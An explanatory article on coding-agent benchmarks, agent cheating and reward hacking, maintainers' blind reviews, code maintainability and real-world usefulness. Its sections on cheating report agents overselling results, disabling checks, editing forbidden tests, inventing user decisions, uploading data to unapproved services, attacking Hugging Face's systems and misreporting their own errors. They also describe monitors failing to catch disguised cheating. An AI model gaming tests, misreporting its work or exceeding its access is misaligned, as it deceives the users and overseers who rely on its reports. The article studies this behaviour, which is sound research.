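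METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

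### Similar behaviour in real work

Developers don't usually set traps for their coding agents, so results from artificial tests may not carry over to normal use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Transluce, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own staff. An AI judge looked for overselling, such as reporting that tests had passed when the agent had never run them, and for weakening a review or test without the user's permission. A second model then argued against each severe case before deciding whether it should stand.

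In the public collection, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling and 1.9% contained severe evasion of checks. One agent considered fixing the errors in some test files but switched off the error checking instead, because that was quicker. In another session, all of an agent's questions to its user came back blank, and the agent made up 16 answers and recorded them as the user's decisions.

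A single user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, perhaps because they had set unusually explicit review rules. The 1.9% figure could therefore be quite different for another group of users. It could also understate the risk for careful teams, since many of the sessions had no checks to evade. Transluce warns against using its data to compare models, because users gave the models different work.

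OpenAI measured a wider range of misbehaviour before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the model real coding requests from its employees that an earlier model had already handled. In about one in 400 tasks, according to Transformer, the new model did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. GPT-5.5 did so less often.

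Both rates are far below those in the hardest tests, probably because much everyday work is easy enough to do without cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. Cheating can also affect people outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

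### Do more capable models cheat more?

The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues generally saw more cheating from stronger models, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Gabor and colleagues tested ten models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found no significant trend in cheating over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the cheating rate fell as capability rose. Across Thaman's 13 models, the correlation between success and cheating works out at about 0.26. Opus 4.5 and o3 were almost equally good at the tasks, but on the standard version Opus 4.5 never cheated and o3 cheated in nearly 12% of runs.

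Part of the conflict comes from task difficulty. As a model improves, it can solve more of a fixed set of puzzles without cheating, so it gains less from cheating on them. But Gabor and colleagues point out that the cheating may just move to harder tasks. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps for stronger models in SpecBench, but those gaps mostly reflect ordinary mistakes rather than cheating.

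ImpossibleBench has the opposite bias. Its tasks stay impossible however good the model is, and it counts an attempt as cheating only if the tests pass, so a weak model that tries to cheat and fails looks honest. This may also explain why agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, while Thaman and Gui found more cheating on harder ones. A complicated codebase can make cheating itself difficult in ImpossibleBench, whereas only the honest work got harder in Thaman's experiment.

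Prompts can change the ranking too. Under ImpossibleBench's loosest prompt, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the contradictory puzzles. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5 almost never cheated, but o3 still cheated on a third of them.

Cheating is also hard to detect, especially in large projects. Zhong and colleagues had AI monitors read successful attempts at impossible tasks, which could only be passed by cheating. The monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on contest puzzles but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did the opposite of what the task asked and justified it as compatibility with older versions, and the monitor accepted this.

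Suppose one model cheats in 5% of runs and a monitor catches 90% of those runs, while a stronger model cheats in 8% but hides it well enough that the monitor catches only half. The measured rates would be 4.5% and 4%, so the stronger model would appear to cheat slightly less. To find out whether stronger models cheat more, researchers would need to compare models on tasks that are equally hard for each, with equally reliable detection.

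### Why do agents cheat?

Training is a likely cause, because a model rewarded for passing tests gets the reward whether or not it cheated. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples after its initial training, cheated in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

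Training experiments support the same explanation. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), all four open models began to cheat during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Explicit prohibitions delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. The researchers had supplied information about the test environment in advance, so the experiment shows that rewards can teach a model to use a known trick, but it does not show how easily a model would discover one.

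*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes similar training for the open model gpt-oss-20b. Some versions had first received character training, which is meant to give a model good values, but they still learned to cheat.

Gui argues that agents learned to search for hidden answers because their training environments contained some. That would explain why they kept searching when there were none to find, but Gui did not examine how any of the models were trained.

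Unclear instructions are also part of the explanation. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol oversteps partly because it reads instructions too permissively and partly because it is eager to finish the task. In 72% of the cheating runs with visible reasoning in Thaman's tests, the agent explicitly justified what it did, often by saying the shortcut was more efficient. An agent told only to complete the task might reasonably take such a shortcut. But vague instructions can't explain why some agents in ImpossibleBench edited tests after being told not to.

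Some tasks also leave an agent no honest way to pass. In EvilGenie, agents cheated far more on the nine faulty puzzles than on the clear ones. GPT-5 cheated far less on impossible tasks when it could ask for help. Some SWE-bench Verified tasks put agents in a similar position because their tests require a name that the issue never mentions. If developers use such tasks for training, only agents that guess, remember or cheat will earn the reward.

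Impossible tasks can't fully explain cheating, because models also cheated on Thaman's benchmark, where every task had an honest solution. Cheating probably comes from a combination of training that makes a model more inclined to take shortcuts and hard or unclear tasks that prompt it to take one. Reinforcement learning doesn't make frequent cheating inevitable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were also trained with it and never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks.

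## Would maintainers accept the code, and can others build on it?

An agent can attempt a task honestly, pass a fair set of tests and still write code that a project's maintainers don't want. Maintainers have to read, debug and extend whatever they merge, so they care about maintainability, which is how easily people can understand and change code later. SWE-bench doesn't score maintainability. Researchers have studied how much this matters by asking maintainers whether they would merge patches that pass the tests, and by having agents extend code that agents wrote earlier.

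### A blind review by maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two work on scikit-learn (machine learning), one on Sphinx (documentation) and one on pytest (testing). These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The pull requests came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

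METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the projects on GitHub. As in their normal work, the maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes. They gave their main reason for any rejection and estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable.

METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a given patch, which matters because many developers hold AI code to a higher standard. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers on how willing they would be to accept, without asking for an explanation, a change that had passed the project's automatic checks. For changes that only reorganise code, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher. METR's blinding was imperfect, since a maintainer might recognise a model's style or remember a fix that the project had merged years ago.

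The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks on such old code, so METR told them that the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests in the patches, because the agents had no instructions to write any. This favored the models, since many projects would insist on tests.

METR counted patches that failed SWE-bench's tests as rejected. This would be unfair if the tests often failed good patches, so the maintainers also looked at 31 failing patches from 27 tasks. They found a valid patch for only one of those tasks. OpenAI's audit found far more unfair tests, but it covered only tasks that a strong model had trouble with.

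### Adjusting for strict reviewers

Two maintainers can disagree about the same patch, and a project's standards change over the years. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 gold patches, all of which the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure:

adjusted rate = raw rate / 0.68

If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, the model's adjusted rate is 50%. The automated scores need no adjustment because every gold patch passes the tests.

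Averaged over the five models, the acceptance rate, adjusted for maintainers' strictness, was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The study's counts imply that about 56 of every 100 attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 21 of those, or about 31 after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches even after the adjustment. The gap appeared in all three projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

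The size of the adjustment is uncertain. With only 47 gold patches, the true acceptance rate for human code could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so a raw rate of 34% could mean an adjusted rate anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. If maintainers recognised some of the gold patches, the 68% acceptance rate for human code is too high, and the models did somewhat better than the adjusted rates suggest.

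METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if a maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the gold patches reached that level. The models still scored only about half as high as they did under automated grading, so the rejections weren't mostly about minor fixes.

The difference is larger when expressed as a 50% time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are short, but METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon.

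### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers rejected passing patches mainly because they didn't properly fix the issue, broke other code, or were badly written, for example by being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. Patches with either of the first two problems are false passes, which better tests could in principle catch. Only the third problem concerns maintainability, so style accounts for just part of the 24-point gap.

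The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 hardly improved on 3.7 Sonnet's acceptance rate, but many of its failures were now working patches in poor style. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

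Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review, so METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. It expects that better prompts could fix many of the quality problems.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, gives some idea of how much work such a patch still needs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that had taken the maintainers of two large projects 1.3 hours on average, and it passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. The four that passed all needed more tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. The staff estimated that finishing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each.

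That is about a third of the time the original work took, so an unmergeable patch could still save its user a lot of effort if it is quick to read and check. The estimate is very rough because it comes from four patches and from people who don't maintain the projects. The tasks were also much bigger than those in the later study: the human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 for the gold patches from SWE-bench Verified.

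### Are newer models more acceptable?

In METR's 2026 study, automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates. The standard error was 5.5 points, so this could easily be chance. The difference shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only models that led the field when released, and in scikit-learn acceptance rates rose faster than automated scores. METR considers the evidence on the trend weak.

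Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* reanalysed the acceptance rates and concluded that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. It tested three patterns (a steady rise, a single jump in late 2024, and no change) by leaving out a data point and predicting it from the others. No change had the smallest squared error (0.0100), followed by the jump (0.0117) and the steady rise (0.0129).

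Five models are far too few to support that. Each acceptance rate comes from about 95 tasks, so its standard error is nearly five points, or about seven after the adjustment. A sloping line fitted to so few noisy points will often predict worse than a flat one even when there is a real improvement. An acceptance rate also counts broken patches and working patches in poor style equally as failures, and with Claude Opus 4, many failures had shifted from the first kind to the second. The reanalysis does show that METR's data contain no clear sign of rising acceptance during 2025.

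The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. Entropic Thoughts notes that users reported another improvement in ability with later models, but that nobody had measured those models' merge rates as carefully. Nobody seems to have repeated the blind review with current models yet.

The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 projects, along with the conditions a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch that violates any condition marked as a blocker scores zero. Other patches earn points for how many of the conditions they meet, including those on style and readability. Tests check the program's behaviour, and an AI judge reviews most of what tests can't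 measure.

One of the tasks asks for a function called `LOG_WARNING` that handles every warning message in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. Anyone running the program today would see the right message, but if a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of the warning would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, and a test that checked only the program's output would have missed it.

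When FrontierCode came out in June 2026, the best model, Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores can't be used to extend METR's trend, because the tasks are harder and patches are judged against a fixed list of conditions rather than read by maintainers. They do suggest that the problem didn't end with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition, which has a commercial interest in the subject, keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't easily check whether the conditions are reasonable.

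GPT-6 Astra's higher score in September may reflect further progress or the extra instruction OpenAI gave it. The version of the test also matters, because the revision described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* gives zero to any run that looked up a solution online.

### Programs that have to keep growing

A patch for SWE-bench is a small change to code that people designed. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when agents have to extend code they designed themselves. Its 36 problems are each divided into three to eight checkpoints, 196 in total. At every checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the program it has written so far, but no record of how it wrote that program.

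In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to search Python files for pieces of text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific code throughout the first version will have to rewrite much of it to support the other languages. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to decide how to structure it, and it can't see the tests.

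None of the 15 models tested in the paper passed every checkpoint of even one problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. This is a harsh measure because the tests from earlier checkpoints run again each time, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT-5.5 passed the core tests, which cover what the specification explicitly mentions or shows, at 66.8% of checkpoints.

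Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the structure of the code changed. Their first measure, erosion, relies on cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and grows with every `if` or loop. They give each function a mass,

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

and define erosion as the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with a CC above 10:

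erosion = mass of functions with CC > 10 / mass of all functions

For example, a function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200. Two functions with a CC of 5 and 25 lines each have a mass of 5 × 5 = 25. Only the first function is above the threshold, so erosion is 200/250 = 80%. High erosion means most of the program's logic is in a few complicated functions, which are hard to change safely.

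Like any proxy, erosion can mislead. Cutting the large function into four pieces with a CC of about 6 each would reduce erosion to zero, even if the cuts were arbitrary. No agent in the study was trying to lower its erosion score, so the measure is more trustworthy there than it would be as a training target.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. One pattern is writing out the logic for finding the smaller of two numbers instead of using Python's built-in function.

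Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It used seven nearly identical pairs of branches to handle seven command-line options, though one small helper function could have handled them all.

### Agents' programs next to human projects

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby programs to major frameworks. Erosion averaged 0.34 in the human projects and 0.68 in the agents' programs, while verbosity averaged 0.19 and 0.44. Popular projects were no cleaner than obscure ones. The agents' code also deteriorated faster. Its erosion grew by 0.026 per checkpoint, compared with a median of 0.005 per sampled commit (a saved change) in the human projects.

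The comparison of growth rates is weak because a checkpoint adds a whole set of features, while a commit may change a single line. The levels are easier to compare, but the two groups wrote different kinds of software, and no human programmers attempted the benchmark's problems. The patterns used to detect wasteful code also come partly from complaints about AI-written code, so they may miss bad habits that are more common in people. The erosion measure doesn't have that bias, and agents scored twice as high on it as people did.

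Snorkel AI, a company that helped fund the benchmark, publishes results for newer models. These are some of them, with the human average for reference:

| Code written by | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human projects | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high effort) | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (extra high) | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
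| Claude Opus 5.5 (extra high) | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra (extra high) | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

The newer models write much less redundant code, and GPT-6 Astra writes less than the human average. Erosion has improved less consistently, and the share of checkpoints passed has barely changed since GPT-5.5. Effort also affects the results. At medium effort, Claude Opus 5.5 passed slightly more checkpoints (14.3%), but its erosion was 0.70. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page doesn't label the prompt behind each run, and some older entries match runs where the agent was given special instructions about quality, so small differences between rows may come from the prompts rather than the models.

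Those instructions had a large effect in the original paper. The standard prompt only told agents to solve the problem and keep track of the packages they used. An "anti-slop" prompt listed habits to avoid, such as needless checks and overcomplicated designs:

| Model | Erosion, standard prompt | Erosion, anti-slop prompt | Checkpoints passed, standard prompt | Checkpoints passed, anti-slop prompt |
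|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had lower erosion than the average human project. Some of the messy code therefore came from the instructions rather than an inability to write cleaner code. METR suspected the same of its own results. But even with the prompt, the code usually got worse from one checkpoint to the next, and only GPT-5.4's code improved.

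Cleaner code didn't help the agents pass more tests either. GPT-5.5 fully passed 29 checkpoints without the anti-slop prompt and 18 with it. That drop may be partly chance, but if eroded code had been the main reason for failures at later checkpoints, halving the erosion should have led to more passes.

### The same task on human and agent code

A more direct way to measure maintainability is to have someone change the code and see whether they succeed. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built a framework called CodeThread to do this with existing benchmarks. They start with code that has an unresolved issue (a bug or missing feature) and delete the bodies of the relevant functions. An agent then rewrites those functions from a description. They keep its version only if it passes every test the human version passed and still fails the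 tests for the original issue.

This produces two versions of the same project, one with human code in those functions and one with agent code. A second agent then tries to resolve the original issue in each version, and the benchmark's usual tests check the result. It uses the same model both times, so any systematic difference should come from the code it inherited.

Patel and colleagues applied this to 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, including FeatBench, a set of requests for new features. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when an agent built on agent code instead of human code. It covers only tasks for which all four models had produced a usable first version.

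| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-Bench Pro | FeatBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.1 | −3.1 | −7.7 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5 | −1.0 | +3.1 | +0.8 | −12.5 |
| GLM 4.7 | −3.0 | −3.1 | −13.1 | −6.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −6.1 | −3.1 | −6.9 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, better in three, and the same in one. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. The FeatBench results cover only 16 tasks, so Claude's gain of 6.2 points comes from one task and GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points from two. The SWE-Bench Pro results are more reliable because they cover many more tasks. On that benchmark, GPT-5's score barely changed when it worked on its own code, while the other three models lost between 7 and 13 points.

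In 454 cases across all models and benchmarks, an agent succeeded when it started from one version of the code and failed when it started from the other. The successful version was the human one in 64.3% of these cases and the agent one in the rest. Some of these cases are due to luck, but luck alone would favour both versions about equally, so it can't explain the imbalance.

### Complexity doesn't explain the difference

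Patel and colleagues tested whether agent code is harder to build on because it is long and complicated, using four common measures of maintainability, including cyclomatic complexity and the number of executable lines. They fitted a statistical model to 405 of the cases with different outcomes to see which features predicted that only the human version would lead to success. None of the four measures, applied to the inherited code, had a detectable effect.

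The clearest warning sign in the inherited code was a change in how it handled bad input or errors. For example, the human code might stop with an error when an object lacks some property, while the agent's code silently substitutes an empty value. Both versions pass the existing tests if no test covers that situation. With such a change, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. If the human version would otherwise be the successful one in 60% of the cases where only one version leads to success, this raises its share to about 73%.

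The human version also tended to win when the agent wrote a longer second patch for the agent code than for the human code, and when the task was fairly easy. Together, all the features explained only a small part of the outcomes. An AI judge traced the failing test to the changed error handling in 20.6% of the failures it examined, so most of the disadvantage remains unexplained.

This result raises a doubt about what CodeThread measures. Its final tests come from a project built on the human code, so they may expect that code's errors and default values. An agent's version that makes a different but equally sensible choice could then fail without being harder to maintain. Models may also have memorised the original fix, which fits the human code better than the agent's. Both effects would make agent code look worse than it is. But real projects also have other code that relies on the old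 behaviour, and silently changing what happens to bad input would cause trouble there too.

### What happens in real projects

Developers already submit large numbers of agent-written pull requests, and the records are public. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers had merged 73.5% of the agent-written pull requests it examined that reorganised Python code. Many of the merged changes triggered new Pylint warnings, though they often removed old ones too.

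This rate is far higher than the acceptance rates in METR's study, but they aren't comparable. The person who submits an agent's patch may have discarded several worse patches or corrected this one before submitting it, and may be a maintainer of the project. METR's maintainers reviewed every first attempt that passed the tests.

Rejections are just as hard to interpret. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers closed most of the unsuccessful pull requests without feedback or because nobody was working on them any more. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had labelled as low-quality AI output, most of which they had closed without comment. When maintainers gave reasons, some cited missing evidence that the change worked, while others refused AI contributions on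 principle. A merge rate therefore reflects maintainers' attitudes and spare time as well as code quality.

Other studies follow whole projects over time. Patel and colleagues cite several large analyses of GitHub in which duplicated code and churn (the rewriting of recent code) increased as AI assistants spread. Orlanski and colleagues compared 321 of their human projects before and after January 2024, roughly when AI assistance became common. Erosion was higher afterwards in 59% of them, but the median increase was only 0.014, about half the increase in an agent's program over a single checkpoint.

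None of this can establish that agents caused the changes. Projects tend to become more complicated as they grow, and erosion rose over the recorded history of 53% of the human projects, which isn't far below 59%. The January 2024 date also doesn't show which projects used AI or how much. Even with that information, a comparison could mislead, because teams that adopt agents may differ from teams that don't. For example, a team under pressure to add features quickly might be more likely both to adopt an agent and to write messy code, with or without its help. METR and CodeThread avoid much of this problem by keeping the tasks the same, though their setting is more artificial.

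### Does readability matter if agents do the maintaining?

Programmers value readable code because people have to read it, so some coding standards may matter less if agents take over maintenance. METR raised this possibility in 2025, noting that AI systems have more memorised knowledge than people, work faster and cost less. It considered the idea somewhat unlikely, since documentation and clean code seem useful to anyone working on a large project.

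In CodeThread, an agent did the second task every time, and agents still did worse when building on agent-written code. Handing maintenance to agents therefore doesn't remove the problem. However, complexity and length, the features human reviewers complain about most, didn't predict which version would fail. An agent may cope well with a function that a person would find unreadable, but still fail because of an unexpected default value.

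The anti-slop results from SlopCodeBench also partly support the objection, since much cleaner code didn't lead to more passes. But CodeThread involves only one further change and SlopCodeBench at most seven, and the harm from a bad structure may take longer to appear. The average price of a checkpoint more than doubled between the first and the last, which may be an early sign of that harm, although the later specifications may have been harder.

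*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) tested whether agents benefit from different designs than people do. It had agents design libraries, which are collections of reusable code, and then had other agents write programs with them. Claude Opus 5.5's libraries scored 4.9% higher than the established ones, but in 11 of the 15 tasks the designers had reproduced the established design. When the designers were told to write only for agents and to test their work on them, they copied less, and their libraries scored slightly lower than the established ones. So far, designs that people made for people seem to suit agents about as well as any that agents have produced.

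There is less evidence about teams in which people still read and change the code. Patel and colleagues didn't test how well human developers build on agent code, because they would have had to recruit many developers.

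## Do higher scores go with more useful work?

A model that writes untidy code may still help more than one that can't fix the bug at all, so maintainers' objections to individual patches aren't enough to show whether higher-scoring models are more useful.

People draw three different conclusions from coding scores. They may take a score of 70% to mean that a model will complete about 70% of real tasks, or that it will be more useful than a rival that scores 65%. They may also assume that when scores rise from year to year, usefulness rises too. Suppose three models score 50%, 60% and 70% on a benchmark and complete 15%, 20% and 30% of one company's tasks. The models complete far less of the work than their scores suggest, but the scores rank them correctly, and usefulness rises with the score.

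### Does 70% mean 70% of the work?

Higher scores usually don't go with more useful work. METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests, and scores on private code can be much lower than scores on public benchmarks. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten tasks, such as calculating taxes and migrating customers, from codebases the company licensed from other businesses. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, although it had scored 67.4% on DeepSWE. Each model attempted every task eight times, but ten tasks are a very small sample of what companies need.

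Scores can be lower still on a wider range of work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of professional tasks in fields from chip design to law, and the best model scored 12%.

A benchmark percentage carries over only to tasks of a similar kind and difficulty, with a similar standard for success, so neither of these lower figures is the true one. Kan and colleagues wanted a benchmark to challenge the strongest models, so their tasks are probably harder than everyday work. A company whose bugs resemble those in DeepSWE might well see a success rate close to the DeepSWE score.

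### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

An employer can test models on its own tasks instead of guessing how similar those tasks are to a benchmark's. Epoch AI did this in October 2026 with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each of six models received a workspace, a Google account, and about the same background information as a new employee. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

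Epoch AI graded the results against requirements that it would also apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. They stress that this doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met mainly the easier requirements.

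A high average can also go with few finished tasks because a model must meet every requirement to finish a task. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only about 36% of the time.

Some of the failures were errors of judgement that a unit test would be unlikely to catch. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported this as an important finding about those models instead of a mistake in its own setup. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's style but still designed a cluttered chart. Models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis.

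In November, Epoch AI tested six models again, including newer versions of the two leaders. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

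These tests are good evidence that a model can lead the benchmarks and still be unable to take over an employee's task. They can't show how often this would happen elsewhere, because other employers have different tasks and standards. A single task can also change the average a lot. If the November round had about 11 tasks, as the October round did, one task that Fable 5.2 completed perfectly and GPT-6.2 Astra failed completely would account for nine of the 17 points.

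The choice of tasks also affects the headline result. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers remove the tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will always make it look as if models can't do the job.

### Do scores rank models correctly?

A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this to combine results from many benchmarks into a single number for each model. Large differences on such an index are probably meaningful. For example, Mantell and Stewart give scores of 157 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from early September, and 166 for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released to the public in October.

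Small differences are much less reliable, as a comparison of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 makes clear. Astra leads on the overall index but trails on the version for software engineering, as Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, points out. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Fable 5.1 ahead on both of that testing firm's main indices. The table adds results from other benchmarks and from Epoch AI's October test:

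| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 74.1% | 67.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Epoch AI's overall index | 166 | 164 |
| Epoch AI's software engineering index | 164 | 167 |
| Artificial Analysis' coding agent index | 67 | 70 |
| Artificial Analysis' general index | 61 | 66 |
| Real-SWE (private code) | Second place | 38.8%, first place |
| Epoch AI's own work, October | 65% | 65% |

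Of the eight measures, Astra leads on three, Fable 5.1 leads on four, and they tie on one. The model with a clear lead on DeepSWE is behind on Real-SWE, so someone who looked at only one of these tests would choose a different model depending on which test it was.

The correlation between two benchmarks also depends heavily on which models are compared. In OpenAI's September table, the correlation between DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for six leading models is −0.31, though with only six models that could easily be chance. Adding a seventh model that scored zero on both would raise the correlation to 0.76, because both benchmarks would place it far below the other six. Two benchmarks' scores can therefore correlate strongly across many models but barely correlate among the best ones.

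Epoch AI's results show the same problem when scores are close. By late October, GPT-6 Astra had scored 169 on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 had scored 166, but they tied on its work tasks. In November, their successors roughly tied on the index but were 17 points apart on the work tasks. Another test of professional work favours OpenAI's model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank it first on their 206 tasks but consider it bad at software engineering. The two tests cover different work, so both results could be right.

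Models with high scores also tend to do well on tests that are hard to prepare for, which suggests that their scores aren't just the result of practice. The top two models on Real-SWE's private code were also among the leaders on public benchmarks. In Epoch AI's October test, the leading commercial models beat the models that anyone can download, which struggled even with well-defined tasks.

Epoch AI has also compared results on an old and a new test outside coding. Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, came out almost a decade ago, and models know a lot about it from their training data. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the highest difficulty, and 35% at the highest difficulty of the sequel, which came out this year. The sequel's top level is easier, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Astra plays the new game better. But a model that had only memorised advice about the first game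 would probably have done badly at the second.

Even a correct ranking may make little difference to a buyer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, argues that Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Price matters too, and in Artificial Analysis' tests, GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5 on the coding agent index at less than half the cost per task.

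### Do programmers work faster with AI?

A more direct test of usefulness is to time people with and without the tool. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The main models were Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

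The models had some skill at this kind of work. When METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt tasks from two of the trial's projects by itself, it passed the maintainers' tests in more than a third of runs. Yet experienced developers lost time when they used it or a similar model.

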